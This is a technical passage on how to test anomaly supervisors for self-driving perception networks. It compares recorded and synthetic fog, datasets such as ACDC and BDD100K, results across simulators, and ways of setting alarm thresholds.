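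Night drives often have emptier roads. For their dataset *DrivIng*, Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) drove the same 18 km route through city, suburbs and highway by day, at dusk and at night. Frames had an average of 20.6 labelled objects by day, 15.0 at dusk and 12.8 at night. The labellers marked the objects in the lidar data, which doesn't depend on daylight, so they can't simply have overlooked cars in the dark. Rößle and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to usual city traffic patterns. A supervisor that reacts to empty roads would thus get some credit for detecting night.

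To correct for this, the tester can compare night frames with day frames that have about the same number of objects. As a second check, the tester can replay the recorded traffic in the CARLA copy of the whole route that comes with DrivIng. Playing the daytime traffic under a night sky, and the night traffic in daylight, would separate the effect of the light from that of the traffic. DrivIng's weakness is that its more than 63,000 labelled frames come from only one drive in each kind of light, so anything peculiar to the night drive is part of the "night" condition.

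The route can matter as much as the weather. Gohari and colleagues drove four routes in fog, rain, snow and three kinds of light, which is a rare design among recorded datasets. The table gives the mean average precision, in percent, of YOLOv8 before fine-tuning. (It leaves out their low-light condition.)

| Route | Direct sunlight | Fog | Rain | Snow | No light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 29.7 | 36.7 | 38.8 | 30.9 | 37.2 |
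| Highway | 34.9 | 16.8 | 19.5 | 25.7 | 12.9 |
| Residential | 27.0 | 26.4 | 44.8 | 35.0 | 23.7 |
| Rural | 48.8 | 53.1 | 44.3 | 47.7 | 28.2 |

On the highway, the detector's scores in sunlight and fog differ by 18 points, and on the rural road it did slightly better in fog. But if a tester had only the sunny rural images and the foggy highway images, fog would seem to lower the score by 32 points. Each score comes from only 30 labelled images, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Still, the scores in fog alone range over 36 points, so I would not trust any comparison of weather conditions that doesn't keep the route fixed.

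The results in the table also cast doubt on using sunshine as the normal condition. On the campus route, where Gohari and colleagues also recorded ordinary good light, the detector scored 41.7% in good light, 36.7% in fog and 29.7% in direct sunlight, so a low sun shining into the camera can be worse than fog. Only the campus route is suitable for a complete test of normal against bad conditions, because the other three routes have no recording in ordinary good light.

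### Pairs of images from the same place

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a dataset of Swiss roads, controls the route more tightly. The team recorded real fog, night, rain and snow, then drove each route again by day in clear weather. To pair the images, they aligned the full GPS tracks of the two drives so that matched positions were as close together as possible. This works better on routes with loops than matching each position to the nearest one. The dataset has 4,006 images in bad conditions (1,006 at night and 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow), each paired with a clear daytime image of the same scene from roughly the same viewpoint.

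Each recording has only one bad condition, so the foggy images contain no rain or darkness. Within a recording, any two selected images are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. No place appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, even under different conditions. ACDC therefore meets both requirements for a split: training and test images show different roads, and the inliers and outliers within a test show the same roads.

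Comparing scores within each pair shows whether a supervisor responds to the change in weather, which AUROC alone doesn't show. Suppose a supervisor gives a village street a score of 0.2 in clear weather and 0.4 in fog, and a city street 0.5 in clear weather and 0.7 in fog. The AUROC is 0.75, because the foggy village scores lower than the clear city. But within each pair, the foggy image scores 0.2 higher. The supervisor responds to fog, but it responds more to the difference between village and city, which changes the score by 0.3.

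The clear images also helped with labelling. Labellers first marked only what they could identify in the bad image, then used the clear image and the original video to fill in the rest. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded which pixels changed in the second step, which shows where even a person could not rely on the bad image alone. They used this record to test the softmax share as a measure of confidence, with a score that rewards low confidence on exactly those pixels. DeepLabv3+, a common segmentation network, scored 67.8% with the softmax share and 70.0% when they set its confidence to 100% everywhere, so by this score the softmax share was worse than no supervisor. The score is strict, though, because it gives no credit for rejecting a pixel that a person can identify but the network mislabels.

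ACDC still has a confound, because the camera was in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A supervisor could score well on these last three conditions by detecting reflections or dirt on the glass. A few clear-weather drives with the camera behind the windscreen would show whether it does. Traffic also differs within each pair, and the snowy images may have been taken in a different season from their partners.

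For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of each recording in which the adverse condition was intense. ACDC is therefore a poor source of borderline cases, such as light fog near the limit of an operational design domain. *FogDrive* (2026) adds that nobody measured the density of ACDC's fog, so a tester can find out whether a supervisor detects the fog, but not at what visibility the supervisor starts to raise alarms.

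The perception network's errors also differ between the four conditions. DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes reached an intersection over union (IoU) of 50.0% in rain, 45.7% in fog, 42.0% in snow and 25.0% at night. All five Cityscapes-trained networks in the comparison did worst at night and did better in rain than in fog. In SHIFT's simulated weather, however, the pixel-labelling network did worse in rain than in fog. The amounts of rain and fog may explain the reversal, but a tester shouldn't assume that the order of difficulty in a simulator holds on real roads.

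### Moving to another dataset

A tester can also take the inliers from one dataset and the outliers from another. In their 2024 paper, Henriksson and colleagues did this with the Mahalanobis supervisor, which measures how far a pixel's output is from correct training outputs of the same class. They tested PSPNet and two versions of DeepLabv3+, all trained on Cityscapes. One version of DeepLabv3+ is built on the large network ResNet101 and the other on the smaller MobileNetV2.

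The datasets needed comparable classes and a record of where each image was taken. All of them share the 19 classes of the Cityscapes benchmark. KITTI-360 and the Audi dataset A2D2 supply GPS positions. BDD100K has positions in its separate object-detection part, so the study kept only the segmentation images that could be found there.

Henriksson and colleagues then assumed a safety requirement of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage. Coverage here is the share of pixels, not images, that the supervisor accepts, and risk is one minus the IoU on those pixels. If some threshold meets both conditions, they count the whole dataset as in-distribution for that network. Each cell below gives the IoU before any rejection, the AUROC of the supervisor, and the coverage at 15% risk.

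| Test set | Images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 500 | 82.5%, 0.89, 99.2% | 80.1%, 0.88, 98.2% | 81.0%, 0.88, 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 training | 49,004 | 74.4%, 0.77, 94.6% | 71.7%, 0.73, 62.2% | 76.1%, 0.80, 98.3% |
| KITTI-360 validation | 12,276 | 72.8%, 0.76, 86.2% | 70.9%, 0.72, 46.4% | 74.7%, 0.79, 93.5% |
| BDD100K, United States | 3,281 | 46.9%, 0.63, 0.08% | 47.6%, 0.61, 0.06% | 57.5%, 0.73, 0.61% |
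| BDD100K, Israel | 362 | 45.1%, 0.61, 0.16% | 42.0%, 0.54, 0.01% | 57.3%, 0.69, 0.07% |
| A2D2 | 41,277 | 59.4%, 0.64, 0.27% | 52.8%, 0.61, 0.01% | 68.8%, 0.69, 42.7% |

The supervisor is useful on KITTI-360, where rejecting 14% of the pixels lowers PSPNet's risk on the validation part from about 27% to 15%. On BDD100K, the supervisor would have to reject more than 99% of the pixels to reach the same risk, which would leave the car with almost no view of the road.

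The pass mark makes some small differences look large. The ResNet version of DeepLab fails on A2D2, but it would pass if the permitted risk were 15.24% instead of 15%. To pass on BDD100K's American images, it would need a permitted risk of 28.59%. Calling both datasets out-of-distribution hides how much closer it came to passing on A2D2. The MobileNet version passes on one part of KITTI-360 and fails on the other, although both come from Karlsruhe.

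PSPNet was the most accurate network on Cityscapes, but the ResNet version of DeepLab was better on every other dataset, by more than 10 points on BDD100K. A manufacturer that chose its network by the Cityscapes result would have picked the one that did worse on the other datasets. On several datasets, PSPNet's risk went up as the supervisor became stricter, which means the supervisor was removing correctly classified pixels and keeping misclassified ones.

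The study set out to examine whether recording location matters, but Henriksson and colleagues say that differences in labels and camera position had a major impact. Some comparisons in their table support this. The Cityscapes validation images come from cities not in the training set, yet the IoU was only about 4 points lower than on the training images. KITTI-360 and A2D2 were both recorded in Germany, but PSPNet did 13 points worse on A2D2. From BDD100K's American images to its Israeli ones, PSPNet lost less than 2 points and the ResNet version lost almost nothing, though the MobileNet version lost more than 5.

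In A2D2, the labels are a likely cause. The dataset divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, for example by separating drivable cobblestone from normal street. If the scoring doesn't merge the two, a network that correctly recognizes a cobbled street as road can be marked wrong, and an alarm on those pixels then counts as correct. Henriksson and colleagues suggest merging such classes and retraining the networks on images from several datasets for a fairer comparison. For BDD100K, a tester could leave out the images in which the camera doesn't point straight ahead and see how much of the drop remains.

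The coverage figures are also better than a car could achieve. For each image, Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds between the smallest and the largest distance in that image. They call this "infeasible for online usage" and say that it shows the supervisor's optimal performance. Suppose the pixels' distances from the training data range from 1 to 5 in a clear image and from 10 to 50 in a strange one. With the middle threshold for each image, 3 and 30, the supervisor rejects a pixel at distance 4 in the clear image but accepts one at distance 20 in the strange image. A car needs a single threshold fixed in advance. With a threshold of 6, it would accept all of the clear image and reject all of the strange one. The table therefore shows how well the distance ranks the pixels within an image, and the coverage with a single threshold for all images could be quite different.

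## Checking whether synthetic scenes can stand in for real ones

Recorded drives contain real fog, but the tester can't thicken it or drive through it again with different traffic. Synthetic scenes allow both, and they are useful as long as the supervisor responds to synthetic fog much as it does to real fog. The table compares recorded drives and synthetic scenes as sources of outliers.

| | Synthetic scenes | Real scenes |
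|---|---|---|
| Control | The tester can change the fog alone | Traffic, light and season often change with the weather |
| Cost | High to set up, then low per image | High per image, for both recording and labelling |
| Danger | None | Someone has to drive in the fog |
| Label quality | Exact in a simulator; doubtful if an image generator moves objects | Poor where even people can't see what is there |
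| Variety | Any combination of conditions, but few different objects | Endless detail, but few examples of rare weather |
| Realism | Unknown until checked | Complete, for that camera and region |
| Repeatability | Exact with the same software version and random seed | The tester can replay a recording but not repeat the weather |

Labelling is a large part of the work of preparing real scenes. Sakaridis and colleagues report that each bad-weather image in ACDC took an average of 3.3 hours to label. The 4,006 images would therefore take about 13,200 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. Labels made with less effort can be worse than no labels. BDD100K's labellers treated bad-weather images like any others, and Sakaridis and colleagues consider the labels for those images unreliable.

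Comparing anomaly scores alone doesn't require these labels, so even a team that tests mostly in a simulator can collect a small set of real data.

### Alarms caused by the rendering

A supervisor trained on real photographs also learns their grain, lens blur and the texture of worn asphalt. Simulated images lack some of these features even in clear weather. If the supervisor raises an alarm on simulated fog, the cause may be the rendering rather than the fog, but the alarm still counts as correct because the image is in the outlier set.

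To check for this, the tester first runs the supervisor on synthetic scenes in clear weather. Let $\bar{s}$ be the average anomaly score of a set. The difference between synthetic fog and real clear weather then has two parts:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{syn. fog}} - \bar{s}_{\text{real clear}} = \underbrace{\big(\bar{s}_{\text{syn. clear}} - \bar{s}_{\text{real clear}}\big)}_{\text{rendering}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar{s}_{\text{syn. fog}} - \bar{s}_{\text{syn. clear}}\big)}_{\text{fog}}$$

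Suppose the supervisor's average score is 10 for real clear roads, 25 for synthetic clear roads and 32 for synthetic fog. Rendering then accounts for 15 points of the increase from real clear roads to synthetic fog, and the fog for only 7. Without the check, fog would seem to account for all 22. With a threshold of 20, the supervisor would probably raise alarms on most of the synthetic images, foggy or clear. The tester should therefore calculate the AUROC with synthetic clear images as the inliers.

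Rendering can also make fog harder for a supervisor to detect. Likelihood-based supervisors tend to rate simple images as normal, and a simulated road is often simpler than a real one. If synthetic clear roads score 4 and synthetic fog scores 11, the fog has again raised the score by 7, but the supervisor rates the foggy images as almost as normal as real clear ones.

Subtracting the average score on synthetic clear roads from the average on synthetic foggy roads doesn't always measure the effect of fog accurately, because the effects of rendering and fog may not be additive. Thick fog covers the flat textures that raise the score on synthetic scenes, so part of the rendering effect may disappear, and the difference then understates the effect of fog. Some scores also have an upper limit. A softmax score with two classes can't exceed 0.5, so if synthetic clear roads already score 0.48, fog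 can add at most 0.02. The tester can detect both problems only by measuring how much real fog raises the score on real roads.

The same control works for fog added to photographs. The tester runs the clear photograph through the whole process, including any resizing and compression, with the fog density set to zero, and uses the result as the inlier. *Fail2Drive* (2026) applies a similar idea to complete driving systems in CARLA. It pairs each altered route with an unaltered one at the same location with identical traffic, so that any difference in driving comes from the alteration. It does not claim that its results transfer to real roads.

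Training on synthetic images reverses the problem. Henriksson and colleagues trained their highway supervisor in Pro-SiVIC, so rendering could not have caused its alarms on simulated fog, but it might raise an alarm on every real photograph. Driving networks trained in simulation also have trouble with real data. *PCLA-Bridge* (2026), a tool for running CARLA-trained driving agents on other image sources, reports that the agents hesitated on real camera images and hardly pressed the throttle. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) tested object detectors for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full frames. Detectors trained only on CARLA data did poorly on real data, and adding even small amounts of real training data improved them markedly.

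### Pasted objects and real ones

To test whether supervisors that score individual pixels notice unknown objects, researchers often paste objects into street photographs. A supervisor may then detect an object by the edges and colours that pasting produces, rather than because the object is unfamiliar.

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) tests methods on both pasted and real objects so that the results can be compared. One part consists of 1,000 hidden test images of Cityscapes streets, with animals, furniture and other objects pasted in from a general photo collection. Another part uses new objects from the web every three months, so that nobody can tune a method to a fixed list. The third part contains real photographs from Lost & Found, a dataset of small obstacles placed on roads, recorded with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues relabelled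 these images in more detail and kept 275 for the hidden test. A method that does well on the pasted objects and much worse on the real ones may be detecting the pasting.

They also tried to make the pasting harder to detect. For the web objects, they softened the outlines, adjusted brightness and colour to the surroundings and added colour noise. A later version also had blur and glow effects. In the first part, they put synthetic fog on the street in some images but not on the objects. This stops a method from simply comparing each image with the known Cityscapes photographs. But a method could then detect a clear object in a foggy street by its lack of fog, so a tester should look at the foggy and fog-free images separately.

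A method could rank differently on Lost & Found even if it hadn't learned to recognise pasted objects. The real photographs show housing estates, industrial areas and car parks rather than the usual Cityscapes streets, and the objects are mostly very small. A method that handles large objects well could drop in the ranking because of their size alone. To check, a tester could paste objects of the same size into the Lost & Found scenes, at similar positions. If the method still does much better on the pasted objects, object size and scenery can't explain the difference.

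*SENSE-VAD* (2026) is a video benchmark for detecting abnormal behaviour near roads. Most of its clips come from the CARLA simulator, but it also includes real clips of normal and staged abnormal behaviour so that a detector can't score well just by learning CARLA's rendering.

### Whether artificial weather predicts losses in real weather

Artificial fog may affect the perception network differently from real fog, even if the supervisor reacts to it. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using more than 20 segmentation networks, all trained on clear Cityscapes images. They measured the networks' intersection over union on Cityscapes validation images altered with 15 standard artificial effects, each at the middle of five strengths, and then on ACDC's images of real fog, night, rain and snow. A correlation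 near 1 between the two sets of scores means that the networks that did well with the artificial effect also did well in the real conditions.

| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 effects | Average of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic effects are a reliable proxy and that researchers don't need to collect images in real bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the claim, which is too strong for fog and night. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. That share is 75% for snow, 12% for fog and 7% for night. A picture of frost laid over the photograph predicted the ranking in real fog better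 than the artificial fog did.

The high average may also reflect differences in general quality between the networks, which range from an early design of 2015 to large models of 2023. A generally better network probably does better on noise, blur, snow and everything else, which would produce a high correlation even if none of the artificial effects resembled real weather. This makes the low value for fog more striking, because differences in general quality should have raised it too.

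Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss. Suppose three networks lose 2, 4 and 6 percentage points in artificial fog and 20, 30 and 40 in real fog. The two sets of losses correlate perfectly, but anyone who relied on the artificial fog would badly underestimate the loss in real fog.

However, the result for fog doesn't rule out every kind of artificial fog. The effect that Agnihotri and colleagues used ignores distance, while the fog in Foggy Cityscapes and in simulators thickens with distance. The night result is even less informative, since the standard brightness effect makes images lighter, not darker. The artificial set also consists of Cityscapes photographs, whereas ACDC was recorded on other roads with another camera, so some of the disagreement may be due to those differences. Adding distance-dependent fog to ACDC's own clear images would remove them. The study had no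 artificial rain, so it doesn't show whether such an effect predicts accuracy losses in real rain. It also measured the accuracy of perception networks, and supervisors could respond differently.

### The same tests in two simulators

If a result depends on the simulator, it is unlikely to hold on the road. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same driver-assistance tests in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The system under test, PeVi, warns the driver of pedestrians in front of the car. The team copied it unchanged into both simulators and built the same scene in each, a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. They left out buildings and shadows to keep the scenes alike, but the pedestrian was a man in PreScan and a woman with a different running style in Pro-SiVIC, which also had mountains on the horizon.

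A search program then varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find near-collisions. It ran 40 times in each simulator and produced ten scenarios per run, or 400 per simulator, all with a collision or a near miss. Borg and colleagues called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. The totals were similar, with 229 unsafe scenarios in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC.

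The agreement broke down when they ran each scenario in the other simulator:

| Scenarios found in | Unsafe there | Still unsafe in the other simulator | Safe there | Unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 | 171 | 38 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 164 | 0 |

When rerun in the other simulator, 189 of the 400 PreScan scenarios changed between safe and unsafe, compared with 24 of those from Pro-SiVIC. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that two simulators agree on individual tests. A tester using only PreScan would have reported 151 dangerous situations that Pro-SiVIC did not reproduce.

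Of these 189 changes, 106 were not about perception. The car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough in Pro-SiVIC for a near miss, probably because the two simulators compute movement differently. In the other 83, PeVi detected the pedestrian in one simulator but not in the other, which could be due to the simulators' sensor models as well as to movement. A supervisor test that uses still images isn't affected by how cars and pedestrians move, so it might transfer between simulators better than these tests did.

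In both simulators, PeVi missed the pedestrian whenever the car drove at 72 km/h or more. Borg and colleagues recommend relying mainly on results that can be reproduced in several simulators. They did not vary the weather, so their study does not show whether the simulators' results would differ more in fog. The highway supervisor's perfect scores on fog and city streets both come from Pro-SiVIC, and repeating those tests in a second simulator would be a natural first check. The choice of simulator can also affect which system seems best. In the tests reported in *PCLA-Bridge*, no driving agent was the best in every simulation engine.

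### A model car and its virtual copy

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a simulator with a physical car. They used a one-sixteenth-scale self-driving car on an 11-metre indoor track and built a virtual copy of both. They matched the camera's position, field of view and frame rate and covered the virtual floor with a photograph of the real track. Three types of network (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) steered the car from camera images. They trained each type separately for the real and virtual tracks, using 30 laps of human driving on each.

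In ordinary driving, the distributions of steering angles for the simulated and physical cars were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars followed different paths. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that this is because real images are noisier and the car's mechanical parts respond with a delay. They point out that comparing only the steering angles would have made the simulator seem faithful.

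They then applied 19 artificial effects to the camera images during the drive, each at five strengths, with one lap for each combination. The counts below are totals of their results for the three networks.

| Effect | Laps in each world | Completed without leaving the road, virtual | Completed without leaving the road, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
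| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |

The numbers of clean laps were close, at 88 in the simulator and 79 in the physical world. But the physical car was much more sensitive to changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, and its failures were more serious. It left the track without recovering in 191 laps, compared with 152 in the simulator. Of the 285 combinations of network, effect and strength, 58% were equally severe in both worlds, 27% were worse for the physical car and 15% worse in the simulator.

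Stocco and colleagues laid the same artificial fog, frost, snow and rain over the camera images of a simulated car and a physical one. They compared the two cars, not artificial weather with real weather, so their weather result need not contradict Agnihotri and colleagues, who found artificial fog to be a poor guide to real fog. The weather effects were also so strong that 56 of 60 laps failed in one world and 53 of 60 in the other, so the test could hardly reveal a difference between them. Milder fog, at which about half the laps succeed, would have been more informative.

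Deliberate attacks on the network gave the opposite pattern. Stocco and colleagues added a fixed, faint disturbance designed to push the steering to one side. It never harmed the physical car more than the virtual one. They think the clean, predictable images of a simulator are easier to attack. A simulator can make a system seem too safe in one test and too fragile in another, so a tester can't correct its results with a single safety margin.

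Their most useful result for supervisors is that the steering network's uncertainty was higher in the physical world than in the simulator, even in ordinary driving. They measured uncertainty by running the network several times on each image with random parts switched off and calculating how much the steering angles varied. The difference was negligible for DAVE-2 and large only for Epoch. This variance can serve as an anomaly score, but a threshold set in the simulator could produce too many false alarms on the real car.

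The simulator gave the wrong level for the uncertainty score, but its ranking of the tests was a fairly good guide to which ones to repeat with the physical car. The team took 86 tests that the virtual car had passed and selected the 42 with uncertainty above the median. The physical car failed 25 of the 86, and 21 of those failures were among the selected tests. A random selection of 42 would contain about 12 of them.

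These results all come from one small track without traffic, driven at walking pace. The networks were also trained separately, so a difference between the two cars may come from the worlds they drove in or from their networks having learned different things, as retrained networks often do. Borg and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same system in both simulators.

### The same output for different reasons

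A perception network can also give the same output for a real image and its synthetic counterpart while relying on different parts of the scene. For example, a network might steer by the lane markings in the photograph and by the edge of the sky in the synthetic image. The outputs could then differ when fog hides the markings.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested whether synthetic scenes can stand in for real ones, using 96 photographs from the driving dataset KITTI. The rendered dataset Virtual KITTI 2 recreates the same drives frame by frame. They trained ten diffusion-based image generators to draw each scene in the style of Virtual KITTI from a map of its object classes. They then ran three fixed networks on each photograph and its matching generated image to predict the steering, the drivable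 area and the lane lines.

To find the evidence a network relies on, they search for a small change to the image that shifts the network's output. Let $g(x)$ be a single number that summarizes the output for image $x$, such as the steering value or the average probability of a lane line. The search starts from $x$ and looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\big(g(x') - g_{\text{target}}\big)^2 + w \cdot \mathrm{mean}\,|x' - x| + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

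where $g_{\text{target}}$ is the original output shifted by 0.1. The second term keeps the change small. The third, the total variation, is large for speckled images and so favours smooth changes. After 60 or 80 steps, the program takes the smallest change that produced at least 80% of the wanted shift. The evidence map shows how much each pixel changed, averaged over the colour channels. Large values mark places where a small change has a strong effect on the output.

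The distance between two maps is their mean squared difference on a grid of 16 by 16 cells. For example, if the maps had only two cells, lane and sky, the real image's map might have the values 0.04 and 0, and the synthetic image's map 0.01 and 0.03. The distance would then be $(0.03^2 + 0.03^2)/2 = 0.0009$.

If similar outputs implied similar evidence, pairs with high output agreement would have a small evidence distance, and the rank correlation between the two would be strongly negative. It was weak for all three networks:

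| Network | 96 main pairs | 60 pairs from two other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Appearance was hardly more useful for the two other scenes, which the generators had not seen in training. The exception was the drivable-area network, for which closer resemblance went with more similar evidence (−0.41). Resemblance was measured against the rendered Virtual KITTI image rather than the photograph, so the study didn't test whether a photorealistic image would preserve the evidence better.

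The outputs also agreed rather poorly, averaging 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines on scales where 1 means perfect agreement. For lanes especially, the correlation mostly reflects differences between bad and slightly less bad agreement. A better simulator might show a stronger relation.

Weak correlations could also mean that the maps are mostly noise. To check this, Safaei and colleagues trained two copies of the steering network. One learned to read a small corner patch whose brightness encoded the steering value, and the other learned to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 test images, the two copies matched the original network's output equally well. But the evidence distance from the original was about twice as large for the copy that used the patch, and its map concentrated on the patch in every image. So, at least for steering, the method can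 detect a network that produces the right output from the wrong evidence. A similar control for the other two networks did not work.

The team also tried to use the evidence distance to improve the generators. They trained one of the ten generators in the ordinary way and guided the other nine: three by output agreement, three by the evidence distance and three by the evidence for each class of object. None of the nine had a significantly smaller evidence distance than the ordinary generator. The three guided by the steering network produced broken scenes in all 36 images of a separate check. An earlier study by some of the same researchers reported an improvement, but it adjusted only a few generator settings and used a different test, so the team can't tell which difference explains the failure. With 96 pairs, they may also have missed a small benefit.

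Safaei and colleagues computed the evidence in a second way to compare the results. The distances from the two methods agreed well for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). The researchers therefore recommend their method for finding suspicious scenes, not for ranking generators. They also note that the main test covers only three scenes, a single camera and still images, and that a low evidence distance doesn't show that a car is safe.

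That test also did not include fog or supervisors, but it still gives a reason not to infer a supervisor's behaviour from the network's outputs. A Mahalanobis supervisor may read values from inside the network, and these can differ between two images that get the same steering angle. The tester should compare the supervisor's own scores on matched real and synthetic images, which also takes less computation than producing evidence maps.

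### Matching a small real set

The comparison should start with pairs of real images that show the same places in fog and in clear weather, as in ACDC. The number of drives matters more than the number of images, so 60 pairs from ten drives are better than 600 from two. The tester estimates the visibility in each foggy image from the loss of contrast on objects at known distances, then adds artificial fog of the same density to the matching clear image. A copy of the clear image, processed the same way but without added fog, serves as the control. Each place then has four images: real clear, real fog, processed clear and artificial fog. For fully simulated scenes, exact pairs require a digital copy of the road. Without one, the tester can only match the type of road, the traffic, the light and the visibility.

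The next step is to run every supervisor on all four images and rank them by AUROC, separately for the real and synthetic images. In an invented example, an autoencoder gets 0.98 on artificial fog, a Mahalanobis score 0.91 and the softmax score 0.78, while on real fog they get 0.84, 0.90 and 0.71. Someone choosing by the synthetic results would pick the autoencoder, but the Mahalanobis score does better in real fog. With only three supervisors, the two rankings would agree by chance one time in six, so it helps to include more. A rule based on average brightness is a useful addition, because if it does very well on artificial fog and poorly on real fog, the artificial fog is probably too uniform.

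To check whether a difference in ranking is more than chance, the tester can draw ten drives at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculate both rankings. If the tester does this a thousand times and the top two supervisors change places in a third of the draws, the real set is too small to show which one ranks higher.

Switching from real to artificial fog can leave two supervisors in the same order but change their scores considerably, so the tester also has to compare the score distributions. For each place, the rise due to real fog is the real foggy score minus the real clear score, and the rise due to artificial fog is the artificial fog score minus the score of the processed clear copy. One way to compare the two sets of rises is the earth mover's distance, which *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists among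 earlier methods for linking a mismatch between image sets to a loss of accuracy. For two sets of equal size, it is the average absolute difference between values of the same rank. If real fog raises the scores by 3, 5, 8 and 12, and artificial fog raises them by 6, 7, 11 and 16, the distance is $(3+2+3+4)/4 = 3$. That is nearly half the average real rise of 7, so alarm rates measured with the artificial fog would be misleading.

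| Result on the small real set | What the synthetic test may support |
|---|---|
| Same ranking, similar rises and similar scores in clear weather | Choosing a supervisor and estimating at what visibility its alarms begin |
| Same ranking, but different rises or clear-weather scores | Choosing a supervisor; alarm rates and thresholds need real images |
| Different ranking | Finding possible failures to look for in real images |

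If the team also wants to use synthetic fog to estimate how many network errors the supervisor catches, it has to label the real images and compare the network's errors on real and synthetic images. Matching anomaly scores are not enough, because synthetic fog could raise the score as much as real fog does and still cause fewer errors.

Testers should state what the synthetic test may be used for and which conditions the real set covered. A suitable statement might be: "For daytime fog with a visibility of 100 to 300 metres, the synthetic test ranks these five supervisors in the same order as 60 real pairs from ten drives. We use it to choose between them, but not to estimate false alarm rates." This statement does not cover rain, fog at night or visibilities below 100 metres. Testers also have to repeat the comparison after retraining a supervisor or the network it reads, or after changing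 the simulator's graphics engine.

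## Setting the alarm threshold and scoring the supervisor

The AUROC lets a tester compare supervisors without choosing a threshold, but a supervisor in a car needs one to decide when to raise an alarm. Engineers should set the threshold using only data from normal driving, because nobody can collect every kind of outlier in advance and a threshold tuned to fog may be wrong for smoke.

### Fitting a threshold to normal driving

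Engineers first choose an acceptable false alarm rate, then set the threshold at the anomaly score that this share of normal images exceeds. The simplest way to find it is to sort the scores and count down from the top. With 10,000 images, a rate of 1% puts 100 images above the threshold, but a rate of 0.01% puts only one there, so the threshold depends on a single image. Fitting a curve to all the scores gives a steadier estimate if the curve has the right shape.

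Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, fitted such a curve for SelfOracle, a supervisor for simulated cars. Its anomaly score $s$ is the mean squared difference between an image and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. They used a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and has a longer tail on the right:

$$f(s) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\, s^{\alpha-1} e^{-\beta s}$$

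The shape $\alpha$ and the rate $\beta$ are the values that make the observed scores most likely. They satisfy

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{\bar{s}}, \qquad \ln\alpha - \psi(\alpha) = \ln\bar{s} - \overline{\ln s}$$

where bars denote averages and $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. A computer solves the second equation for $\alpha$ in a few steps. (The paper prints the first one upside down, which gives the inverse of the rate.)

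For one VAE, the fit gave a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average score is $15/392 \approx 0.038$ and the standard deviation is about 0.010. If $F(s)$ is the share of normal scores up to $s$, the threshold for an accepted false alarm rate $\varepsilon$ is $F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$:

| Accepted false alarm rate | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.076 |

The threshold depends on which curve is fitted to the scores. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would put the 1% threshold at 0.061. If the scores follow the gamma distribution, 2% of normal images exceed that value, which doubles the planned rate of false alarms.

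Stocco, Weiss and colleagues justify the gamma distribution by assuming that each pixel's error follows a bell curve. But a shape of 15 corresponds to 30 independent pixel errors of equal size, and an image has thousands of pixels, so the errors must vary together. The theory is therefore only a rough guide, and the tester should check the fit on new normal drives. With the threshold set for 5%, SelfOracle's VAE raised false alarms in 4.6% of the normal test windows, which lasted about three seconds each. With the threshold set for 1%, the rate was only 0.2%. One possible reason is that SelfOracle averages the score over several frames, which removes isolated peaks, while the gamma distribution describes single frames. A rate below the target means that the threshold is higher than necessary, so the supervisor misses more cases that should raise an alarm.

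### Why the threshold may not hold on the road

The fit treats frames as independent, although frames from the same drive resemble one another. In the DR(eye)VE training set of 16 drives and 120,000 frames, the highest 1% of scores belong to 1,200 frames, or 48 seconds of video. One drive into a low sun could supply all of them. To check, the tester can refit the curve with each drive left out in turn. If the threshold falls from 0.065 to 0.055 without one drive, it depends heavily on that drive. The tester should also fit the curve to drives that were not used to train the autoencoder. The autoencoder probably reconstructs its training images better than new ones, so a threshold based on them would be too low.

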